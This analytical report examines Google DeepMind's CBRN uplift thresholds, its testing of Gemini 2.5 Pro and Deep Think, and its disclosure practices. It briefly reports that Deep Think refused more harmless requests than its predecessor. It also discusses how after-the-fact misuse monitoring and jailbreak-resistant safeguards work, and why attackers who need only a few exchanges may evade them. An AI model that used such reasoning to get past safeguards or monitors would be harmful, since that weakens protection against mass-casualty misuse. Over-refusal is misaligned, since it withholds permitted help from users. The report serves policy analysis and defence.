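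Meta names skill and resources separately, and the distinction affects which abilities it looks for in a model. For cells of low or moderate skill, these include explaining technical material to non-experts, which experts don't need. For two of its three scenarios involving well-resourced experts, they include designing and carrying out work with specialised biological design tools, which a novice could probably do little with.

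Meta also has a general rule that includes cost: an outcome is in scope only if it could not currently be achieved at that scale, by that kind of attacker or "for that cost" without general-purpose AI. Its cyber scenarios explicitly consider whether a model makes an attack significantly cheaper or quicker, much as Google DeepMind's cyber level did in version 2. Neither company put a cost figure on biological or chemical attacks.

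Most of these definitions don't cover a trained scientist without funds. If she wants to reproduce a known agent, she is too skilled for the lower thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Their higher thresholds don't fit her either, because they concern state programmes, novel threats or well-resourced groups. Of the six companies in the Forum's list, only Google DeepMind and Microsoft have wording that clearly covers her. Microsoft's "medium" level applies when a model gives some assistance to an existing expert developing a known threat, whatever the expert's budget.

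Amazon's entry adds the requirement that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Reliability matters most to somebody who can afford only one attempt. A group with Aum's patience and money could use much less reliable advice.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

The closest thing to a resource scale that Google DeepMind cites comes from computer security. In its report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) sorted attacks on AI companies into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas. The budget given for each class is an upper limit for a single operation.

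| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
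| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

From OC1 to OC5, the budget grows a million times and the staff a thousand times. Expertise rises with them, which RAND says is deliberate. Attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to the target, and RAND combined all of these into one scale to allow rough comparison. On the grid, the scale runs diagonally from the untrained person working alone to the state programme. It has no separate class for a brilliant hacker with no money or for a rich group that can't hack. For such cases, RAND advises picking the class that fits best and adjusting.

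Insiders are the exception. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in OC3 with criminal syndicates, even though the employee has far less money and expertise. It does so because the employee's access makes up the difference and defending against either costs about the same. The anthrax letters raise the same problem in biology, if the Justice Department identified the right man. He would appear to be a low-resourced actor, but his job gave him what a well-funded group would have had to build.

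In version 3.1, Google DeepMind uses this scale to make a more specific argument that the attackers in its CBRN definition are unlikely thieves. It doubts that they pose a substantial threat "at the level of OC3 groups". This is the only place where the company ties these attackers to a category defined with numbers. A reader might conclude that "low to medium resourced" means having less than $1 million and ten skilled staff.

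RAND's figures describe people who steal model weights, and the dollar limits cover one break-in. A group with very little hacking skill could fall below OC3 and still spend several million dollars on laboratories, so a group below OC3 isn't necessarily low-resourced. RAND does count well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, which suggests that Google DeepMind has in mind attackers with fewer resources than that. But the company hasn't said where the line falls for people who build weapons, and RAND's scale can't be used to draw it.

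### Can money buy skill?

The argument for treating the two terms as nearly the same is that people who lack money often lack skill, and vice versa. Someone with money can pay for training, recruit specialists or buy tools that have expertise built in. RAND gives an example from computer security, a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device, so the buyer doesn't need to know how to make such a cable. Skill also saves money, because an experienced worker wastes less and knows which expensive equipment the job can do without.

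One version of this argument favors the term "low-resourced". Expert advice used to be expensive, and a chatbot provides something like it for a few dollars. This helps most the people who could never have afforded an expert. It adds less for a rich group, which could have hired one anyway. On this reading, a low-resourced actor is roughly a person who can't buy expertise, and the version 2 wording describes the people for whom a model makes the most difference.

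The assumption that a rich group could have hired its experts is weak. The work is illegal, so a scientist may refuse the offer or call the police. Recruiting only among believers, as a sect might, leaves few candidates. Aum had trained people and money and still failed in biology. If hiring works that poorly, a capable model could greatly help a wealthy group without expertise, and a threshold that covers only low-resourced actors would not count that help. Anthropic's assumption of a funded attacker with a year to spare handles this case better.

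The strongest reason to distinguish low-resourced actors from low-skilled ones is the case of an expert with little money. She already has the practical know-how that is hardest to get from a screen, but she lacks colleagues, time and equipment. For now, a model probably helps her less than it helps a novice, because she has the least need of a tutor and a model can't supply the equipment. That would change as models do more of the work of colleagues she can't afford, such as planning experiments and analysing results. The Forum already lists autonomous research among the abilities to watch, but it reported full consensus only on measuring uplift for low-skilled actors.

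How much the choice between "low-resourced" and "low-skilled" matters therefore depends on what models are good at. As long as models mainly help by explaining things, tests on novices capture most of the danger under either term. Once models can replace staff, a developer that uses "low-resourced" in its threshold also needs to test trained people and include budget in its measurements.

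## Gemini 2.5 and the first alert, spring to August 2025

In 2025, Google DeepMind tested two Gemini 2.5 models against the low-resourced definition. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in late March, had not reached CBRN uplift level 1 and was not close enough to set off the alert. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert, and the company released it with extra safeguards on 1 August, before deciding whether it had reached the level.

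### What the tests measured

Google DeepMind relied on written tests and expert judgement. It reported no study in which untrained people, or people with very small budgets, tried harmless laboratory work with and without either model.

The simplest tests were multiple-choice questions. *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report on the model family (Gemini Team, 2025), describes the information they cover as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. Google published scores on three sets written by other organisations: an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio; three parts of LAB-Bench, on laboratory protocols, cloning and biological sequences; and the biology and chemistry questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It ran each set 100 times with the answer options shuffled and averaged the results, because a model's answers vary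 between runs and can depend on the position of the right option.

Such questions are therefore most useful for helping to clear weak models, and by 2025 the leading models were no longer weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its predecessors on every set, and Deep Think then beat every earlier Gemini model. Stein-Perlman, the critic of version 1, pointed out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that frontier models were outperforming almost all expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The scores also don't account for resources, since a model gets the same mark whether the person asking has a university laboratory or a kitchen.

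The open-ended questions are closer to what an attacker might ask. Each covers one step of a longer process, and specialists grade the answer for accuracy, completeness and how actionable it is. Some are questions a non-expert might ask, while others would challenge someone with a doctorate and years of experience. The scenarios also vary the type of attacker, the equipment and the intended harm, so graders can consider whether the advice would work with cheap equipment. But good answers to separate steps don't show that a person could combine the steps, and graders reading the text can't observe whether a beginner could follow it.

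Google DeepMind wrote open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not chemical ones. The omission is awkward because written advice may help most with chemistry. Danzig's account of Aum Shinrikyo was that trained people can follow a chemical recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes hands-on experience. The company's internal multiple-choice tests included chemistry, but they can't show whether a model could write a usable recipe, and the company depended on outside testers for that.

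An outside group tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on chemistry and biology with a planning exercise. Specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a defined mission. They questioned the model and used its answers to build a plan that had to work within the scenario's limits on time and resources. The plan was then graded on its science and logistics. None of the other methods reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro dealt so directly with limited resources. The participants were experts, though, so the exercise is better evidence about skilled people with limited means than about novices.

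A different group examined radiological and nuclear risks, first with single questions across all topics and then with longer conversations on the riskiest ones. It graded the answers for accuracy, usefulness to an attacker and dual-use potential. It didn't measure uplift, so its results can show that an answer is correct and detailed, but not whether an attacker could have found the same information in a library.

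Google DeepMind paid the outside groups and let them choose their methods. The groups had several weeks with the 6 May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not test the final version. They could turn down or switch off the safety filters to the same extent as ordinary users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Google DeepMind's specialists then rated the severity of the outputs and judged whether any crossed a critical capability level.

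### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the bottlenecks

Gemini 2.5 Pro proved knowledgeable in tests, and Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, that the model might lower barriers for low-resourced actors at several stages. It gave "incremental uplift" over searching public sources by pulling together scattered procedures and filling in gaps. But it did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottleneck stages, and the company concluded that it had not reached the CBRN uplift threshold.

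Bottlenecks matter because an attack can fail at any step. Detailed and accurate help with an easy step can look alarming but add little risk. Suppose an attack has four steps, with chances of success of 90, 80, 20 and 10 per cent. The attacker's overall chance is 1.4 per cent. A model that makes the two easy steps certain raises it only to 2 per cent. A model that helps only with the third step, lifting its chance from 20 to 60 per cent, raises the overall chance to 4.3 per cent.

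The Gemini Team reports that the outside groups found the same weakness. In the chemistry and biology tests, the model often gave accurate information about experiments and problem solving, but the steps were too broad to enable a malicious actor. In the radiological and nuclear tests, its answers were accurate but not technically detailed enough to act on.

Google DeepMind also argued that people could already get many of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs by prompting Gemini 2.0. The definition's baseline is no generative AI at all, so this argument is only indirect evidence. The company had already judged that Gemini 2.0 was safely below the level, so a model that added little to it would probably be below the level too.

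Stein-Perlman wrote that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed that their models of this generation lacked dangerous capabilities but "certainly didn't show that". The published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro give some support to this complaint. Google DeepMind reported rising multiple-choice scores but did not say what score would count as an alert, and it published no grades for the open-ended questions. Outsiders could see that the model was improving but could not tell how close it was to the CBRN uplift threshold.

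Google DeepMind raised an alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro in cybersecurity and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. For CBRN, it expected no model to reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests, but it became less firm about this during the year. In the May model card, it wrote that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, "we can assume" that models developed before the next round would not reach the critical level. In the June technical report, it wrote only that such models were "unlikely" to reach it. Both statements depend on capabilities growing fairly smoothly. The company relied on the same reasoning when it released the 6 May version without repeating the CBRN tests it had run on the March version.

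### The late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three sets of promises that this appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including results on dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly disclose them. That October it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar duty, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 it promised to be open about its risk assessments.

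On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The company published the original *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, which was six pages long, on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. In it, the company said it would publish reports on dangerous capabilities separately, with one "coming soon". The CBRN result was public by 9 May, when the company updated the card.

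Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that results were missing because Google either hadn't finished its safety tests before the release or had adopted a policy of withholding results until the model left its "preview" stage and became available to all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow once the model family was generally available.

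The June technical report doesn't fully settle the matter. The company maintained that it had run internal tests before the release, and the report doesn't contradict this. But the outside testing the Gemini Team described focused on the 6 May version, about six weeks after the public first had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. So Bankston had a point about outside testing, even if the internal tests were complete.

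The dispute returned in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and objected that Google had refused to confirm whether government agencies had tested the model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. This reply, five months after the release, answered the question about government testing but not the complaint about when the company published its results.

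Much of the argument is about whether a preview counts as deployment. Google treated a full report as due at general availability, just as version 2 required an approved safety case only before general availability. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Their definition makes more sense for CBRN risk, because an attacker can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product.

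### Deep Think sets off the alert

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and takes longer to answer. Google DeepMind released the model on 1 August with the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The company wrote that it had run its full set of evaluations because of "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. Version 2 called for tests on any of the company's most powerful models that showed such differences.

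It didn't specify which differences it meant, but the general benchmarks show several large ones. Deep Think scored 34.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 21.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 60.7 per cent against 31.6 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and 87.6 per cent against 74.2 on a programming test. None of these results concerns weapons, but they suggested that the earlier CBRN tests might no longer be a reliable guide.

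The model often answered the open-ended CBRN questions in more detail than its predecessors, and sometimes more accurately, but it still did not consistently get through every bottleneck. The company then organised a further exercise with eight internal and seven external experts. They chose scenarios based on early results and examined every part of an attack, working from what a low-resourced actor would need to carry it out. Afterwards, the company asked them how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save.

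The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but they estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind named this exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert. The alert therefore depended mostly on the opinions of 15 people about events that almost never happen, not on a test score crossing a fixed line, as readers of version 2 might have expected. Those opinions may be the best evidence available, but another panel might well have reached a different answer. The survey also covered only part of what "low-resourced" could mean. It covered time saved, and the company mentioned no estimate of money or staff saved.

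In interim results, outside testers reported better planning and some specific, usable technical help, along with inconsistencies and errors that only someone with expert knowledge would notice. These errors are less reassuring if the attacker has scientific training. A novice could follow a wrong instruction without realising it, but a trained scientist with no money, who also counts as low-resourced, might spot the mistake and correct it.

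The company concluded that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios and stages to reach the alert threshold. It said "further study" was needed to determine whether the model had reached the critical capability level. Its results table had listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as "not reached". For Deep Think, the company wrote in the table that it needed more evaluation and had put "proactive mitigations" in place. It also cautioned that a real-world attack is difficult because it requires restricted tools and materials as well as specialised skills.

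In June, the company thought it unlikely that any model would reach the CBRN level before the next regular tests. By 1 August, it could not rule out that a model in the same family had done so. The extra tests for exceptional jumps caught the change before release, as intended. But an alert should ideally come while a model is still clearly below the level, and this one came when the company couldn't tell whether the model had already reached it.

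Google DeepMind said that the model had reached the early warning threshold, but expressly left open whether it had reached the critical capability level. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* got this almost backwards. It reported that the model "may have reached" the early warning threshold, and that in practice this meant it could significantly aid low-resourced actors in developing weapons of mass destruction. That help is close to the definition of the critical capability level itself, and the company had found uplift only in some stages of some attacks. It would have been equally wrong to report that the model was below the level.

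### Why the company released the model

Google DeepMind had three main courses open to it under version 2 once a model set off an alert, and it could combine them.

| Possible response | When version 2 suggested it | What happened with Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Put release or further development on hold | Available safeguards might not be enough | The company announced no hold |
| Do more tests | The model is still far from the critical level | The company continued its study after release |
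| Add safeguards | In most response plans | The company added them before release and wrote a safety case |

Google DeepMind handled the release largely as if Deep Think had reached the critical capability level. It prepared a safety case, which version 2 required only for models at such a level, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. Only subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use Deep Think, and they could make a fixed number of requests a day in the Gemini app.

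This reasoning is sound. Safeguards that are good enough for a model that has reached the level are also good enough for one that hasn't, so the company can release the model before it knows whether the model has reached the level. A finding that Deep Think had reached it would not have required tighter security either, because the company said that it already met the recommended RAND level 2. But the argument depends entirely on the safeguards. If they were weak, the unanswered question about the model's abilities would matter a great deal, and holding the model back would have been safer.

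Under version 2, a response plan "may" involve a hold, but Google DeepMind has since stated its position more firmly. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* quoted Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, as saying in 2026 that "we would not be launching" if a model were reaching a critical level without appropriate mitigations.

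### The safeguards on Deep Think

The company began with threat modelling. Its experts and outside partners worked out how a low-resourced actor might try to cause mass casualties, then looked for the complex steps on which success depends. The company wanted to concentrate protection on those steps so that the model could still help students and doctors with most other work.

Google DeepMind described the main barrier only as "model-level and system-level interventions" that stop the model from giving material help with CBRN attacks. It said it could update them quickly in response to new kinds of misuse, and that limits on the number of requests made dangerous information harder to extract. The model refused more harmless requests than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 9.9 per cent lower on a test of following instructions while remaining safe. The company did not say whether the CBRN safeguards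 had caused these changes.

A two-stage monitoring system supplements that barrier. Software reviews past use and flags possible misuse, and then people, including CBRN specialists, examine the flagged cases. Because the software doesn't have to keep up with live conversations, it can be slower and more thorough. If the reviewers confirm a serious case, the company may disable the account. Separate red teams keep trying to get around the protections, both with jailbreaks made for one question and with "universal" ones that work on many.

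The company argued that building a weapon takes a long time and would require many conversations with the model, each of which is another chance to catch the attacker. This argument is weaker for attackers who need only a few exchanges. If monitoring has an independent 2 per cent chance of catching each harmful exchange, it has a 98 per cent chance of catching someone who needs 200 of them, but only an 18 per cent chance of catching someone who needs ten. A skilled attacker who is stuck on one problem may need very few. This monitoring also happens after the conversation, so the attacker may already have the answer when a reviewer sees the conversation.

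### Similar decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two rivals had made the same kind of decision in the preceding three months. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are stricter measures against misuse and the theft of model weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out because the model's results were so much better than its predecessor's. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* adds that acting early would let the company refine the measures before it needed them.

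OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the launch as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated further safeguards, including refusals and a system that flagged potentially unsafe requests for expert review. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point to Fortune (2025).

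All three companies acted before they had proof, so their decisions don't show that any model had crossed its developer's threshold. OpenAI applied its "High" rating and Anthropic its ASL-3 standard, while Google DeepMind added safeguards but left the model's status undecided. OpenAI's rating was easier to understand, but readers could mistake it for a finding about what the model can do. Google DeepMind's wording was more exact, but The Decoder's report shows that people could misread it too.

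### A safety case that outsiders could not read

Google DeepMind did not publish the safety case for Deep Think. It listed the types of safeguard but gave no figures for how well they worked, such as how long testers spent trying to get past them, how often they succeeded or how many harmful requests the monitoring missed. Stein-Perlman complained that the company had published almost nothing about its safeguards and had not even said that it used classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous outputs. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline and decent evidence that their protections were robust, though not a complete safety case.

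His complaint is a little too sweeping, because the company did explain how its monitoring and account enforcement worked. But he was right on the main point, because the people best placed to doubt the safety case could not see it. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed it, is an internal body that also decides on releases.

He found the company's claim to have reached RAND level 2 security "totally credible" but thought the level was too low. He wanted level 3 because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Google DeepMind's reasoning about poorly resourced thieves does not rule out that possibility.

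The company explained part of its silence by saying it was withholding details of its threat models "to prevent misuse". That is a strong reason for withholding those details, because a list of the steps at which low-resourced attackers usually fail, with notes on where an AI model helps, would be valuable to those attackers. The Seoul commitments also allow companies to withhold information that would increase risk.

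But this reason doesn't cover everything Google DeepMind left out. A failure rate for the safeguards, or the number of hours red teams spent attacking them, need not reveal anything about how to make a weapon. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic published its argument that the safeguards met its standard, but removed sensitive material, including details that might help attackers. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists SecureBio as having carried out biological tests and red-teaming for OpenAI, while Google DeepMind did not identify the specialist groups that tested Deep Think.

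Even with a redacted report from Google DeepMind, readers would have had to rely on the company's own measurements. The company could have gone further by letting an independent specialist read the full safety case in confidence and publish a conclusion. The model card mentions no such review.

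## September 2025: "low to medium resourced" actors and expected harm

Google DeepMind published version 3 of the framework on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after it released Deep Think. It rewrote almost every phrase of the CBRN definition, but Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) did not mention the CBRN level in their announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They focused mostly on a new level for harmful manipulation and on models that might resist human control, and wrote only that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) had the same emphasis and did not discuss CBRN either.

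### From ability to expected harm

Under version 3, a model reaches CBRN uplift level 1 if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A low-resourced actor | Low to medium resourced actors |
| Help | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in reference scenarios |
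| Result | A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Baseline | No generative AI | No generative AI |

The wider range of attackers includes people whom version 2 excluded if read literally, such as a small group with enough money to equip a laboratory. A virologist with moderate funding may also count for the first time since Google DeepMind dropped the expert level. But the company did not define "low" or "medium". Anthropic used the similar phrase "moderately resourced" for state weapons programmes, which it put on a separate, higher threshold. Google DeepMind probably meant smaller actors, because it also wrote that its attackers were unlikely to match the hacking groups in the middle of RAND's scale.

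A reference scenario is a specified path from an actor's intention to severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote that it had developed specific scenarios for each area of risk, but it did not publish them in version 3. The choice of scenarios matters because a model that gave excellent help with a nerve agent would not reach the level if every scenario involved a contagious virus. Fixed scenarios let testers judge successive models against the same attack. They can also include steps beyond the laboratory protocols of version 2, so help with buying materials discreetly or releasing the finished agent now counts if a scenario includes those steps.

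The change from "ability" to "expected harm" is more fundamental. Under version 2, a tester had to work out what a person could do with the model. Under version 3, the tester also needs some idea of how many such people there are, how likely they are to try and how much damage they would do. These facts can change while the model stays the same, so a model could be below the level one year and above it in a later year because more groups had become interested in attacks. METR quotes the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, G42 and Microsoft alongside Google DeepMind's, and all five define theirs by what a model would enable someone to do.

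The new definition makes the level easier to reach by counting more attackers, but also harder to reach, because a large gain in ability no longer suffices if hardly anyone would use it. The company's word "sharpened" suggests that it saw the change mainly as a narrowing. The company also removed the sentence that called its levels conservative.

### Working out the added harm

Google DeepMind did not print a formula, but the arithmetic of expected harm is standard. For each type of actor:

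added harm = number of actors × chance of an attempt × rise in chance of success × size of harm

The total is the sum of the results for all types of actor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a closely related formula for biological attacks, multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that an attacker completes every step and by the casualties from a successful attack.

The numbers below are invented and only show how the formula works.

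| | Low-resourced actors | Medium-resourced groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 20 |
| Chance that each makes an attempt in a year | 1% | 5% |
| Attempts a year | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.3% | 3% |
| Extra successful attacks a year | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Added expected deaths a year | 4 | 100 |

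The model triples the low-resourced actors' chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.3%, and raises the medium-resourced groups' chance by half, from 2% to 3%. The medium-resourced groups still account for 100 of the 104 added deaths because their chance of success rises by more percentage points, they try more often, and they do more damage when they succeed.

The best argument for the new definition is that a tester following version 2 would have looked only at the low-resourced actors. The tester might well have judged tripling their ability "substantial", although it adds 4 expected deaths, and would have ignored the groups behind the other 100.

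These figures are long-run averages. An extra 0.01 successful attacks a year means one more attack per century, which would kill 10,000 people, so nobody could confirm the estimate by waiting to see what happened.

The result also depends on the inputs. If there were 5,000 low-resourced actors instead of 200, the expected deaths from their attacks would rise from 4 to 100, the same as for the medium-resourced groups. A contagious agent could have a similar effect by raising the number of deaths in each attack. The example shows that a modest gain for a stronger actor can matter more than a large gain for a weak one, but not which kind of actor matters more in reality.

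Funded groups may, however, gain more from the same advice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that even extensive help with information may barely raise the overall chance of success while the physical steps remain very hard, and money makes some of those steps easier. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model raises the chance of getting all the scientific decisions right from 10 to 50 per cent. An attacker with a 2 per cent chance of managing the physical work goes from 0.2 to 1 per cent overall, while one with a 40 per cent chance goes from 4 to 20 per cent. Both become five times as likely to succeed, but the gain in percentage points is 20 times larger for the attacker with the better laboratory.

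That advantage may shrink. The same work points to automated laboratories, automated DNA synthesis and AI tools for biological design, which could turn some physical obstacles into informational ones. A model could then help a low-resourced attacker get past a step that used to require equipment and training.

Evidence from other fields doesn't settle which actors gain most from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modeled nine cyberattack scenarios using four similar factors (the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack). Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them, but it didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more, and no single factor was key. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and cyberattacks face few of the physical obstacles that biological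 attacks do. Still, the results give some support to checking several kinds of attacker.

The simple formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but a model might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. If it also doubled the low-resourced actors' chance of making an attempt, from 1 to 2 per cent, the deaths expected from their attacks would rise from 2 a year without the model to 12 with it, an increase of 10 rather than 4. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity. It expresses its judgements in phrases such as "realistic possibility", each tied to a probability range on a scale used for UK government intelligence assessments. A company could use phrases like these if it thought a single figure would look falsely precise.

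*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows what a fuller calculation might involve. In its hypothetical case, threat experts estimate how many attempts novices make, how much time they spend on each and how much damage a success would cause. They then estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed given the time spent on it, with and without an AI assistant. The example assumes that novices who spend less than two weeks have no chance of causing large-scale harm. The example covers only novices, so a company that copied it for version 3 would need a second set of estimates for better-funded groups.

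The estimates are the weak point. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological thresholds observed that a threshold based on likelihood and severity measures risk directly but is hard to apply reliably, because future risks are so uncertain. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this is presumably why developers so often use uplift studies for CBRN instead. Google DeepMind still calls its level a capability threshold, but in practice it is a hybrid, because the company tests what a model can do and then has to judge how much harm would follow.

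### No figure for "severe"

Google DeepMind did not put a number on "severe" in version 3. It removed the phrase "mass casualty event" and the example of a self-replicating agent, both of which had given readers some idea of the scale. The cyber level also no longer requires a tenfold cut in costs, and the level for accelerating AI research no longer includes a doubling of pace.

The wording can be read in two ways. Under the first, each attack must be severe, and any increase in the chance of such an attack counts. Taken literally, this reading would put nearly every useful model at the level, since even a one-in-a-billion increase adds to expected harm. Under the second, the added expected harm must itself be severe. The invented model above adds 104 expected deaths a year, so on this reading it would reach the level if "severe" meant 100 deaths but not if it meant 1,000.

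The extreme form of the first reading is unlikely, because Google DeepMind wrote elsewhere in version 3 that a model below every critical level should not have the capabilities needed to "substantially contribute to severe risk scenarios". The company therefore seems to require a contribution of some size, but it didn't say what size.

This is a common weakness. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies they assessed below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and complained that the companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They want companies to state the maximum risk they will accept as a probability and a severity. Otherwise, they argue, a company sets its tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't examine it. OpenAI is a little more concrete, since its framework treats thousands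 of deaths as severe harm, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

There may be good reasons not to publish a precise figure. A company that announced a tolerance of 50 expected deaths a year would face a public backlash, and its estimates probably couldn't distinguish 50 from 500. But it could publish a rough range or name a past disaster of similar scale. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, asks companies that sign it to define "measurable" risk tiers, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure "severe scale" without a range or comparison like this. California's law provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a regulator would also struggle to prove that a company had misapplied a level of harm with no stated size.

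### What a release requires

Version 3 requires an approved safety case before any external deployment of a model at the CBRN level. Version 2 required one only before general availability, so public previews now need approval too.

The change came a month after British lawmakers sent Google a letter asking it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, though the company did not say the letter influenced the change. Version 3 still doesn't require an approved safety case for purely internal use of a model at the CBRN level, although it does require one for large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research.

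Google DeepMind listed five factors that a safety case "could" consider:

- how far the safeguards have reduced the risk, judged for instance by how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists jailbreaks
- how likely misuse is and what it would lead to, whether the model might become more capable after the assessment, and whether people might get round the safeguards
- the scale of the release, since a small private deployment may carry much less risk than a large public one
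- the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models
- how often related events have happened and how serious they were

The list is optional, and the company gave the factors no weights. The last factor can work in either direction, because frequent misuse attempts would call for stronger safeguards, while few or none would allow weaker ones. But a record of few or no attempts is weak evidence about the risk of rare attacks. In the invented example, the model adds one successful attack by a medium-resourced group every hundred years, so several years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right.

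Approval depends on whether the safeguards have reduced "the increase in likelihood of severe harm" to an acceptable level. An actor's effect on likelihood can differ from its effect on expected harm. In the example, the medium-resourced groups carry out two and a half times as many extra attacks as the low-resourced actors but cause 25 times as many extra deaths, so a reviewer who looked only at the number of attacks would underrate the groups. Google DeepMind includes the consequences of misuse among its five factors, so a careful reviewer could still take them into account.

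Some smaller changes gave the company more discretion. Version 3 requires a safety case to show that severe risks have been "reduced" to an appropriate level, where version 2 said "minimised". It says that staff "may" update the safety case after release if monitoring makes this necessary, where version 2 said that they "will" update it through red-teaming and revised threat models. Google DeepMind also added that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". These changes do not show that the company relaxed its practice, but it would now be harder to show that it had broken a rule.

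### The argument from rival models

The most disputed factor is the comparison with other companies. Google DeepMind reasons that if similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". An attacker who can already get dangerous help from one of those models gains little from another. Strict safeguards on the new model would inconvenience students and researchers while the attacker used the existing one.

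The logic is sound if the models are interchangeable, but they may not be. Gemini might be better at a step where the rival model's advice fails. The rival developer might soon repair its safeguards or withdraw its model. An attacker with two models can also compare their answers, which could expose the kind of mistake that outside testers found in Deep Think and thought only an expert would notice. And an attacker may use Gemini every day but never have tried the weakly protected model, particularly if it comes from a small company.

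The main objection is that every developer can make the same argument about the others. Suppose three companies have equally capable models. If all three have strong safeguards, the models together add 10 expected deaths a year. If even one has weak safeguards, attackers use that one and the total rises to 104. Company A weakens its safeguards and adds 94 expected deaths. Company B and then Company C do the same, each adding almost nothing because attackers can already use A's model. If a critic now asks A to restore its safeguards, A can answer that this would save nobody while B and C stay as they are. B's and C's decisions each look harmless, but the industry ends up in a position that any of the three would have had to reject if all still had strong safeguards.

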